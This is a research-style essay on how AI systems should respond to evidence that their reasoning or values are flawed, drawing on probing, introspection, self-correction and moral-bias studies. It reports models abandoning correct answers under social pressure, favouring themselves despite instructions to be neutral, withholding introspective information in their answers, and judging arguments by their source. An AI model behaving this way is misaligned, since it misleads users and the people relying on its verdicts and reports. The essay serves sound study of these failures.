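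Whether the belief in the software flaw is justified is a separate question. Agolli suggests that if the signal represents whether particular steps of the inference succeeded, and the agent uses it to revise conclusions when those steps fail, there is reason to count the signal among the agent's grounds. The signal would then be higher-order evidence that the self-assessment leaves out. An objectivist could say that the warning doesn't defeat the belief if the agent's total evidence, including the signal, still supports it. On the subjective view, the agent's adverse judgement defeats the belief however good the signal is. Agolli leaves this open, and concedes that even with the signal, a disputed conclusion is only about 56% likely to be well-founded, which may not be enough for outright belief.

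Relying on the signal might look like the bootstrapping that Horowitz objected to in the case of the ten unchecked flights. Agolli answers that evidence of the signal's reliability would have to come from comparing the agent's choices with the facts, which Aisha never did.

### Do current models have such a signal?

No study has shown a real system with both a signal of sound reasoning that determines which conclusions the system keeps after a credible warning and a self-assessment that cannot access that signal. Agolli says the published findings only motivate the idea. Most of those findings concern language models, which AI agents usually run on.

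Researchers study what information a model contains by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from the model's internal activity. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. They measured how often a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. For a small model answering trivia questions, the probe scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The probes did not carry over well to tasks that needed different skills.

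On the same scale, the signal in Agolli's example scores 0.95. A present-or-absent signal that scored 0.85, and was equally error-prone in both groups, would appear in 85 of the well-founded cases and 135 of the ill-founded ones. Keeping a conclusion whenever that signal appeared would score −50, which is worse than deferring. A graded signal that also scored 0.85 might still help a little if the agent kept only the conclusions for which the signal was strongest.

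*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe that scored 0.95 on written mathematical reasoning, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. That stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 when the model was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. On a larger model from the same family, the probe scored only 0.74 on new problems.

These probes predict whether an answer is correct, whereas Agolli's argument needs a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. A model can reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning, or a false one by good reasoning from misleading information. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They restarted two models from many points in their failed solutions to find the fatal step, after which almost no continuation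 reached the right answer. In the larger model, a probe trained on correctness failed to flag 81% of the solutions that had gone wrong in this way. None of the individual probes they tested located the fatal step more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length.

Even a very good error detector may not show which conclusions to keep. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems. Their probes detected the planted errors with scores above 0.98, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

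There is better evidence that models use internal confidence to decide which answers to keep. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how models respond to contrary advice. Agolli reports that they measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its own answer, and that this predicted whether the model would change the answer. The model gave way easily until its confidence passed a certain level, where it abruptly became resistant. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) extends the point to whether a model answers at all. But confidence can reflect more than good reasoning. Models in the 2025 study became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had already given it, which would help preserve a bad conclusion as much as a good one.

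Models also don't automatically use the information a probe can find. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of exploiting their error signal, including altering the model's internal activity and prompting it to revise answers the probe had flagged. Most made little difference or did harm. In one test, subtracting the signal from a model's internal activity raised its accuracy from 33% to 47%, but the same change had no effect on a smaller model. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it.

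### What can models report about themselves?

Condition (b) depends on what information a self-assessment can use. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by adding the activity pattern for a concept, such as bread, to a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. The best performers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials, and only when Lindsey added the pattern at the right depth in the network and with the right strength.

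Newer experiments suggest that models can report more than this. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), an open model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% after the researchers disabled its learned tendency to refuse requests, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised another model's sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. By default, that model answered that nothing had happened, even though its internal activity showed clear signs of the injection. In such cases the information may be available to the model but suppressed in its answers. A designer who looked only at the answers could mistake this for dissociation.

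It is less clear that these successes amount to self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can notice something odd even when they can't reliably say what it is. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The four models tested often mistook the effect of the wording for a change to their internal activity, so they may have been detecting anything unusual. An agent with only this ability could tell that its state was abnormal but not whether an inference had gone wrong.

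Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, come closer to showing a gap between what a model contains and what it can report. They disturbed a model's processing of one sentence out of nine. Early in the model's training, a probe identified the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. Later in training, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Such a gap can therefore close as a model learns, although the model still did much worse when the disturbance was at a different depth.

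Another result makes dissociation look less likely. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models, including Kimi K2 Think and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, to answer questions and rate their confidence. The models later chose between giving the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In most comparisons, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This suggests that a model's stated confidence in an answer and its decision to keep it depend partly on the same internal state. A dissociated agent's self-assessment, by contrast, must lack the signal that guides retention. The result doesn't rule dissociation out, since nobody had warned these models that their reasoning was defective, and a confidence rating isn't a judgement about justification.

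### Checking instead of withdrawing

The veto is sometimes helpful. Agolli describes an auditing agent that finds two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment correctly rates the conclusion as unsupported, but the agent keeps it. This agent should drop its conclusion, even though the conflict between its belief and its self-assessment looks just like the one in the software case.

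So a conflict between a conclusion and a self-assessment doesn't show which of them to revise. A veto would correct the auditor but make the dissociated agent perform worse. Under the opposite rule, which Agolli calls the echo, the agent adjusts its self-assessment to approve whatever conclusions it keeps. This would ruin the auditor's accurate self-assessment. If training rewards agreement between an agent's conclusions and self-assessments, and they agree more often afterward, the agent may be reasoning better, or it may only have stopped judging its conclusions to be unreliable.

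Agolli's alternative, Comparative Authority, treats a negative self-assessment as a reason to examine a conclusion, but not as something that automatically requires withdrawing it. A designer should let the self-assessment force withdrawals only if there is evidence that doing so makes the agent better at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Meanwhile, the agent could mark the conclusion as contested, ask for independent verification, or delay an irreversible action. In the software case, it might try the attack on an isolated copy of the library before reporting the flaw.

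The 1,000 cases show how this can pay. Suppose that a report scores like a kept conclusion, and that a check costs 0.2 points and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked would score 57 − 44 = 13. Checking them first and reporting only the good ones would score

57 − 0.2 × 101 = 36.8

The 39 conclusions that passed the self-assessment are nearly all sound, so checking them would waste points. The self-assessment is therefore useful for deciding what to check, but the agent shouldn't use it to decide what to drop. But if each check lost the agent more than about 0.44 points, it would score better by reporting the disputed conclusions unchecked. For some conclusions, including many value judgements, there may be no good check.

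The agent doesn't have to be akratic to get these benefits. Agolli acknowledges that it would do just as well, and avoid the conflict, if it suspended the adverse judgement and kept only a "verify this" flag. The argument therefore supports rejecting the veto more strongly than it supports akrasia.

Experiments on self-correction fit the proposal reasonably well. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five language models to review their own answers without outside help. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, reviewing turned right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases, and every model improved. On hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 13.25% of its answers from right to wrong and 12.75% from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell slightly. Most of the other models improved on those questions,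 so review without an easy check isn't always harmful. The models were also free to keep their answers, so the study tested self-review rather than a strict veto.

Agolli also recommends giving the self-assessment the information it lacks, while keeping its own checks so that it doesn't just repeat what it is given. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tried something similar. They used a probe to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, and trained the model to state those estimates as its confidence. On kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.542 to 0.113. But the probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, and was much worse at identifying which of several answers to the same question was right. Such training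 might teach the software agent that it is usually good at analysing functions like these, but not whether this particular analysis was sound.

Another option would be to teach the self-assessment how reliable the agent's choices are. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour, but struggled when the task required a long output, such as a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have information about their own behaviour that an outside observer can't infer, though this varies between models and tasks. Investigating a software library is a long task, so it may be one of the harder cases.

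### When does an AI system believe something?

All of this assumes that the agent really does believe that the function is vulnerable and judge that belief unjustified. A language model might state the conclusion in reply to one prompt and reject it in reply to another without believing either statement. Agolli therefore identifies each state by its effects. The agent believes the conclusion if it acts on it and relies on it as an unconditional premise in further reasoning, instead of treating it as a hypothesis to test. It judges the belief unjustified if that judgement affects how it reports the finding, whether it asks for verification and how it answers when asked whether the finding is established.

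Agolli proposes an experiment to test whether there are two such states. Researchers would alter the internal signal but not the warning, to see whether the agent changes what it keeps but not how it assesses itself. They would then alter the evaluator's record while keeping the signal strong, to see whether only the self-assessment changes. If both happened, the conflict would be hard to explain as a single attitude that the agent expresses inconsistently.

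*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether something inside a model resembles a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. The signals that probes find probably don't meet all four, since those that Orgad and colleagues found differed from task to task, and Yuan and colleagues doubt that their models' error signal controls anything. But Agolli's argument requires only that the signal affect which beliefs the agent keeps, not that it be a belief itself.

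Other accounts of belief don't depend on finding a particular representation. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it is rational and has them. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 judgements or decisions, inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

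These results support the claim that capable models have beliefs about patients and games, but the test didn't cover beliefs about whether their own beliefs are justified. Akrasia is also hard to attribute under interpretationism, because the interpreter starts by assuming that the system is rational. An interpreter who thinks akrasia is irrational will look for another description of the software agent, perhaps that it was only repeating the evaluator's opinion. But if no coherent description predicted the agent's behaviour as well as the akratic one, an interpretationist would have good reason to accept that the agent is akratic.

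*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories imply that language agents can have beliefs. These agents reason in plain English sentences that affect what they do next. The paper allows that some philosophers will disagree because these systems are built so differently from people. If the paper is right, an agent might be akratic in a fairly obvious way, by storing both "the function is vulnerable" and "I am not justified in believing this" and acting on each.

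It may still be unclear whether these beliefs belong to one running copy of a model or to the underlying model. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's degrees of belief change as it reasons, so it can be useful to distinguish the two. If one copy investigates the library and a separate copy assesses the investigation, the conflict looks more like a disagreement between colleagues than like akrasia, and the enkratic requirement doesn't apply. Agolli's advice about the veto would be the same, because the designer still has to decide whether one copy may overrule the other.

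## What follows when an AI system's value judgements are shown to be biased?

Researchers can also use a second copy of a model to test whether the first is biased. They give both copies the same case, changing only a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name attached to an argument or the wording of a question, for one of them. If the two evaluations differ, the value judgement is biased. Nobody can run this test on Marta, the official on the football panel, because she can't judge the same file again without remembering it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, point out that tests on people don't show whether any particular decision was biased, but researchers can check a language model's individual decisions.

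A single changed answer may be due to chance. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Depending on the model, 4% to 13% of verdicts changed even when the story stayed the same. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, within that range, but retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3%.

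### Wording and sources

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found two biases in models' moral advice. The study compared four models with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, according to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025). In the dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Unlike people, they also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers "no" both to "Do you leave the call to help?" and to "Do you stay on the call rather than help?"

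At least one of those answers must be wrong, whatever morality requires. The preference for doing nothing is less clearly a mistake, since some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

Newer models have similar problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 1.35 million trials. Huang separated several biases that a simple yes-or-no test mixes together, and measured each on a scale from −1 to +1. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 on the simple test, of which −0.70 was a bias towards the word "no" and −0.21 a bias towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without extended reasoning, looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, Luna showed a bias of +0.42 towards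 the affirmative verdict. This fell to +0.22 at the highest reasoning setting tested.

These influences were strongest where a model was almost undecided and faded where it had a firm view. A general report that a model is biased is therefore better evidence against its close calls than against its firm judgements.

The name attached to an argument can matter as much as the wording. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a preregistered experiment that collected 2,976 ratings of short policy arguments from six AI systems. Each argument appeared under different sources, in separate requests. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument a mean strength of 0.359 when the source was the anti-war group CODEPINK and 0.639 when it was College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings were 0.742 and 0.721. So the gap between the sources depended on what they were supposed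 to have said:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

A fixed preference for one group would have produced the same gap on both arguments. Loi thinks the model most likely gave a lower rating to an argument that didn't fit its source. But the experiment had no version without a source, so it doesn't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the first rating or College Republicans' name raised it. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind.

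Loi thinks a model can sometimes be right to consider sources. If a claim is hard to check, it matters who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it. A conservative institute that argues for a carbon tax gives somewhat different evidence from an environmental group that does. The problem arises when doubt about whether CODEPINK would really say something lowers the score for how well the argument works. In an earlier set of conversations, the same model once wrote that an argument's strength doesn't depend on who makes it. After another conversation, in which its ratings had varied by 0.40, it wrote that one should consider the source, but it never explained when each rule applies.

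### What models do with evidence of their own bias

Models can often describe a bias accurately. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT-4o can explain the preference for inaction in detail and recognise it in its own answers. Recognising a bias does not necessarily mean that a model can correct it.

In the closest test of this, Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 and a small open model 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the same model's "blinded" answer, given when the description mentioned neither. Without special instructions, GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blinded answers by 3.85 on average, on a logarithmic scale of the odds of "yes". When they told it to answer as it would without knowing the person's race and gender, the difference grew to 9.24. Such instructions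 somewhat reduced the models' average favouritism towards particular groups, but made individual decisions less like the blinded ones.

Showing the models a blinded copy's answer worked much better. Both models usually adopted that answer, and the researchers no longer found significant bias for or against any group. The models received a better answer along with the reason to distrust their own, so this differs slightly from the case philosophers discuss. Still, it suggests that a model can use a specific correction even if it can't work one out itself.

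A model that changes its answer when challenged has not necessarily recognised a bias. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, most of them now old, that experts or most people favoured the other answer to a question. On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers under this pressure and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%, so the models were about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

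One reason may be that the models had little basis for their moral answers. Before any pressure, those answers agreed with the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve on two-option questions. Still, if a model retracts a moral judgement when a user calls it biased, the retraction is weak evidence that the judgement was biased.

A model's fluent admission of bias is also weak evidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short texts to authors of known ages, then revealed the answers and asked for explanations. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. When it saw the texts without context, it also had the lowest accuracy, 23%, and the highest average confidence, 88%. The task was factual, and each conversation started afresh, so the model had no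 chance to learn from its admissions.

### A biased judge of evictions

Suppose a city uses a language model to judge whether landlords have treated their tenants fairly. A tenant complains about his eviction in a letter on tenants' union letterhead. The model weighs the file well and correctly concludes that the eviction was fair.

The city then reruns 100 old complaints that came on the union's notepaper, once as they were and once on plain paper. The model finds for the landlord in 70 cases with the union's name and in only 40 of the same cases without it. All of those 40 are among the 70. So of the 70 verdicts for landlords, the proportion that depended on the notepaper is

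(70 − 40) / 70 ≈ 0.43

An official adds a report of this test to the model's input and asks the model to reconsider the new case.

In one version, the model reads the report, disregards it and keeps its verdict. In another, it says that its verdict on this eviction is unjustified because of the bias, but still treats the eviction as fair in the rest of its work. In a third, the city uses a simpler system that can process the report's text but can't represent its own verdicts or how it reached them.

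| View | It ignores the report | It admits the bias and judges as before | It can't represent its own judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective view | Not justified | Not justified | Justified, if it can't evaluate the report |
| Subjective view (Tiozzo) | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Belief about the source (Sturgeon) | Justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Reason to believe something about the source (Casullo) | Probably not justified | Not justified | Unclear |
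| What it ought to conclude (Bergmann, Ye) | Not justified | Not justified | Depends on how far the ideal agent may differ from it |
| Level-splitting (Lasonen-Aarnio) | Justified, but unreasonable | Justified, but unreasonable | Justified |
| Right reason (Titelbaum) | Justified | Justified, and the admission is the mistake | Justified |

These verdicts assume that the model reached its conclusion by weighing the file. If the notepaper had determined the conclusion, the report would have lacked doxastic justification from the start, as many biased judgements probably do. The dispute about recognition concerns the sound judgements that a biased system also makes.

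The second column depends on what the model admits. A model can admit "I am sometimes biased against tenants' unions" and still think this particular verdict is fine, as Marta thought hers was. On the subjective view, such a general admission leaves the belief justified.

In the third column, the simpler system is clearly at fault under almost none of the views, for much the same reason that it is hard to blame Una, who can't think about her own mind. But the simpler system gets just as many cases wrong, and nothing the city tells it will make it more careful, so being less reflective doesn't make it a safer choice.

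### When the bias affects how the system reads the report

Now suppose that the tenants' union ran the test and sent in the report on its own letterhead. The model distrusts the report for the same reason it distrusts the union's complaints, and concludes that the figures prove little.

On the subjective view, the model's belief again counts as justified, so the bias stays protected. It influences the model's verdicts and then leads the model to discredit evidence of that influence. Under Christensen's principle of Independence, the model may not use its low opinion of the union to dismiss a report that challenges that opinion.

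The objective view has more trouble than it might seem. If having evidence requires the ability to evaluate it properly, a bias that destroyed this ability would also prevent the evidence from defeating the belief. An objectivist can reply that the model has the ability but isn't exercising it, and with a model one can test this. If the model finds the same report convincing without the union's name on it, it can evaluate the evidence, and the name is stopping it from doing so. If it dismisses the report with or without the name, the objectivist has to appeal to what the model should have been able to recognise.

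Christian and Mazor tested whether models take the user's side. They gave the models 60 disputes between two people, one of whom was the user, and then showed them the verdict of a copy that didn't know which person was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. This modest difference means that the bias also influenced how the model treated the correction. Christian and Mazor take it to show that the models were sometimes knowingly biased. That goes a little further than the evidence, because a model could give the user's side extra weight without representing this as favouritism.

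Telling a model to be fair may do little to reduce its bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models continued to favour candidates and technologies aligned with their own identity after the researchers told them to be "neutral and unbiased". A model with this preference might judge itself too leniently when it reads a report on its own performance.

The way someone asks for a self-assessment could also distort it. A model with Luna's tendency to give affirmative verdicts might say yes to both "Was your verdict biased?" and "Was your verdict fair?" Huang tested moral dilemmas, not self-assessments, so this is only a possibility. An evaluator could guard against it by asking both questions, or by letting the model answer in its own words. Huang found that models asked for a decision in free text nearly always made one, and that these decisions agreed well with their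 graded ratings of the same dilemmas.

### What the city's officials may believe

Whether the model's belief is justified is a separate question from whether anyone who relies on it has a justified belief. Suppose a clerk, Nadia, has read the city's report, and her only reason for believing that the eviction was fair is the model's verdict. She knows that 43% of such verdicts depended on the union's name, and she can't tell whether this is one of them. That gives her a defeater whatever the model recognises, and even if it reasoned ideally in this case. Similarly, evidence that a witness was drunk would give a jury reason to doubt the testimony even if the witness happened to remember everything correctly.

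Like that jury, Nadia has reason to distrust a source rather than her own thinking. On McGrath's account, the report undermines her inference from the model's verdict even if she has never thought about what her belief is based on.

The question of recognition can still arise for her. If she has read the report but doesn't connect it with this case, the objective and subjective views differ about her, as they do about Aisha. If the report is lying unread on her desk, she is in Ruth's position. And if the city had never run the test, one could argue that it should have, since rerunning 100 complaints on plain paper takes little effort.

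Conversely, Nadia's belief can be justified even if the report has defeated the model's, for example if she reads the file herself and finds strong grounds for the landlord. She might still worry that seeing the model's verdict first influenced her, which would be higher-order evidence of the ordinary kind. It is hard to say how strong that evidence would be. Maximilian Maier, a researcher who worked with Cheung, told Dolan that their study did not examine whether biased advice sways the people who receive it.

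Unlike Aisha in the air, Nadia can check for the bias by resubmitting this complaint on plain paper, several times to allow for chance. If the model keeps finding for the landlord, she has good reason to think that the union's name made no difference, although the verdict might be wrong for other reasons. But a test that looks for the wrong thing can give false reassurance. Someone who ran only the simple yes-or-no test on Luna would see a score near zero and have good grounds for trusting it, because the result wouldn't reveal its bias towards affirmative verdicts.

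### Does training debunk a model's values?

The debunking argument from training seems even simpler than the one from evolution. Developers adjust a model until it gives answers that people rate highly, and people can rate an answer highly even when it isn't morally right.

Cheung and colleagues found direct evidence that training can introduce a bias. They compared a version of Llama 3.1 trained only to predict text with one that its developer had trained further as a chatbot. According to Dolan, the chatbot showed a preference for inaction and a preference for answering "no", and the other version showed neither. Evolution's influence on human judgement can't be tested this way, because there are no human beings whom evolution didn't shape. The Llama comparison supports the narrow debunking argument that if this further training makes a model answer "no" to both a question and its opposite,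 the model's "no" is poor evidence about either.

That argument also avoids Vavova's dilemma about how we could know that a process leads away from moral truth without assuming some moral truths. Contradictory answers can't all be right, so the argument needs no moral assumption. We do need one to show that training has made a model favour inaction too much.

The first stage of training can also pass on biases, because models learn from human writing. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that models copied biased human choices even when the scientific papers describing those choices called them biases. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) adds that models still make racist judgements when a person's dialect is the only cue, even if they speak well of African Americans when asked directly. Passing a direct test of its values may therefore give a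 model and its users evidence that it is fair when it isn't.

None of this debunks all of a model's values at once. If people know some moral truths, training a model on their judgements is partly like teaching, and a pupil's belief can be justified even if she got it from her teacher. The model's values would be about as well supported as the values it learned from, except where training distorts them. Whether that support is enough depends on whether the evolutionary argument against human values succeeds.

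### Which values should AI systems have?

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) takes up that question. Alignment means making AI systems act according to appropriate values, and many proposals assume these should be human preferences. If evolution shaped those preferences without regard to moral truth, copying them into a powerful system could spread our errors.

Dale and Saad treat debunking as undercutting defeat. They claim only that evolutionary debunking arguments affect the choice of values even if there is just some chance that the arguments succeed, not that any of them does succeed.

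The effect depends on what developers want the AI to do. If they want it to follow the true moral theory, debunking arguments can rule out candidate theories or restore ones developers dismissed too quickly. If they want it to follow human preferences, the arguments matter because people may prefer to have their values corrected in light of evidence. If they want a fair procedure for combining preferences, the arguments may affect whose preferences should count. For instance, Dale and Saad suggest that a prejudice against digital minds might come from the kinds of cooperation that were possible for our ancestors. If so, we could have reason to distrust a procedure that left those minds out.

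One of Dale and Saad's cases closely resembles Aisha's. An engineer building an AI system has correct values, but she also has misleading evidence that evolution has debunked them, and she notices this evidence. Dale and Saad think that, intuitively, it isn't true that she should give the system her values. They also mention the opposing view that what we should do doesn't depend on our evidence, and object that evidence ought to guide action. Because the engineer notices her evidence, the case doesn't show what she should do if she overlooked it.

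AI systems may encounter these debunking arguments. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the relevant facts from a system's training. A capable system could rediscover the facts, or notice that someone had left them out and conclude that the arguments must be good. But if developers train a system to take debunking seriously, it may apply such arguments to its own values, since it will know that people chose those values and that people often influence one another in ways that have little to do with truth.

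Dale and Saad think it safer for an AI system to change its values too little than too much, because a wrong response to one philosophical argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response won't make a dangerous system safe. They tentatively propose a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, such as a utilitarian, one that puts duties first, and one that follows common sense. The parliament acts only if most or all members vote in favour. As a test, they suggest giving the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains away our belief that premature death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. If the parliament required unanimity, one vote against would block the proposal.

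The parliament doesn't rely on any member to recognise its own bias. It relies on the members' going wrong in different ways. If each of three members has a 10% chance of being misled, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are misled is

0.1³ = 0.001

If the same argument misleads all the members or none, the chance stays at 0.1. Cheung and colleagues found the same two biases in models from three companies, so members with different instructions, or even from different developers, may not be independent enough. Models that prefer inaction would also strengthen the parliament's own tendency to do nothing. Dale and Saad accept that tendency for the sake of safety but acknowledge that it makes the proposal less suitable for highway driving or combat, where waiting can be as dangerous as acting.

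### What developers tell their models

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that a conclusion in serious conflict with values most people share, such as opposition to murder and lying, should be a strong sign to Claude that its moral reasoning has gone wrong, however convincing that reasoning seems. Claude should also keep to a few absolute prohibitions even when it can't answer an argument against them. Anthropic adds that Claude's agreement with the document is not strong evidence that the document is right, because training produced that agreement.

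This advice works differently from the warning about Aisha's altitude. The sign of trouble is the content of the conclusion rather than how Claude reached it, so even a system that couldn't represent its own judging might be able to follow the rule. The advice also fits Dale and Saad's preference for changing too little. But it relies on widely shared values, which the global evolutionary argument puts in doubt, and it does nothing about biases whose results look ordinary, such as the judgement that an eviction was fair, which conflicts with no value that most people share.

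Loi's proposal is better suited to ordinary cases. Developers have published principles for what AI systems may say and do, and Loi thinks they also need explicit, contestable rules for how systems evaluate claims. One such rule would require a system to answer three questions separately: whether the source would plausibly have made the argument, how credible the source is, and how strong the argument is. GPT-6 Sol could then report that CODEPINK seems an unlikely source for a national-security argument without lowering its score for the argument's strength. If that score still fell, anyone reading the three answers would know which one to check.
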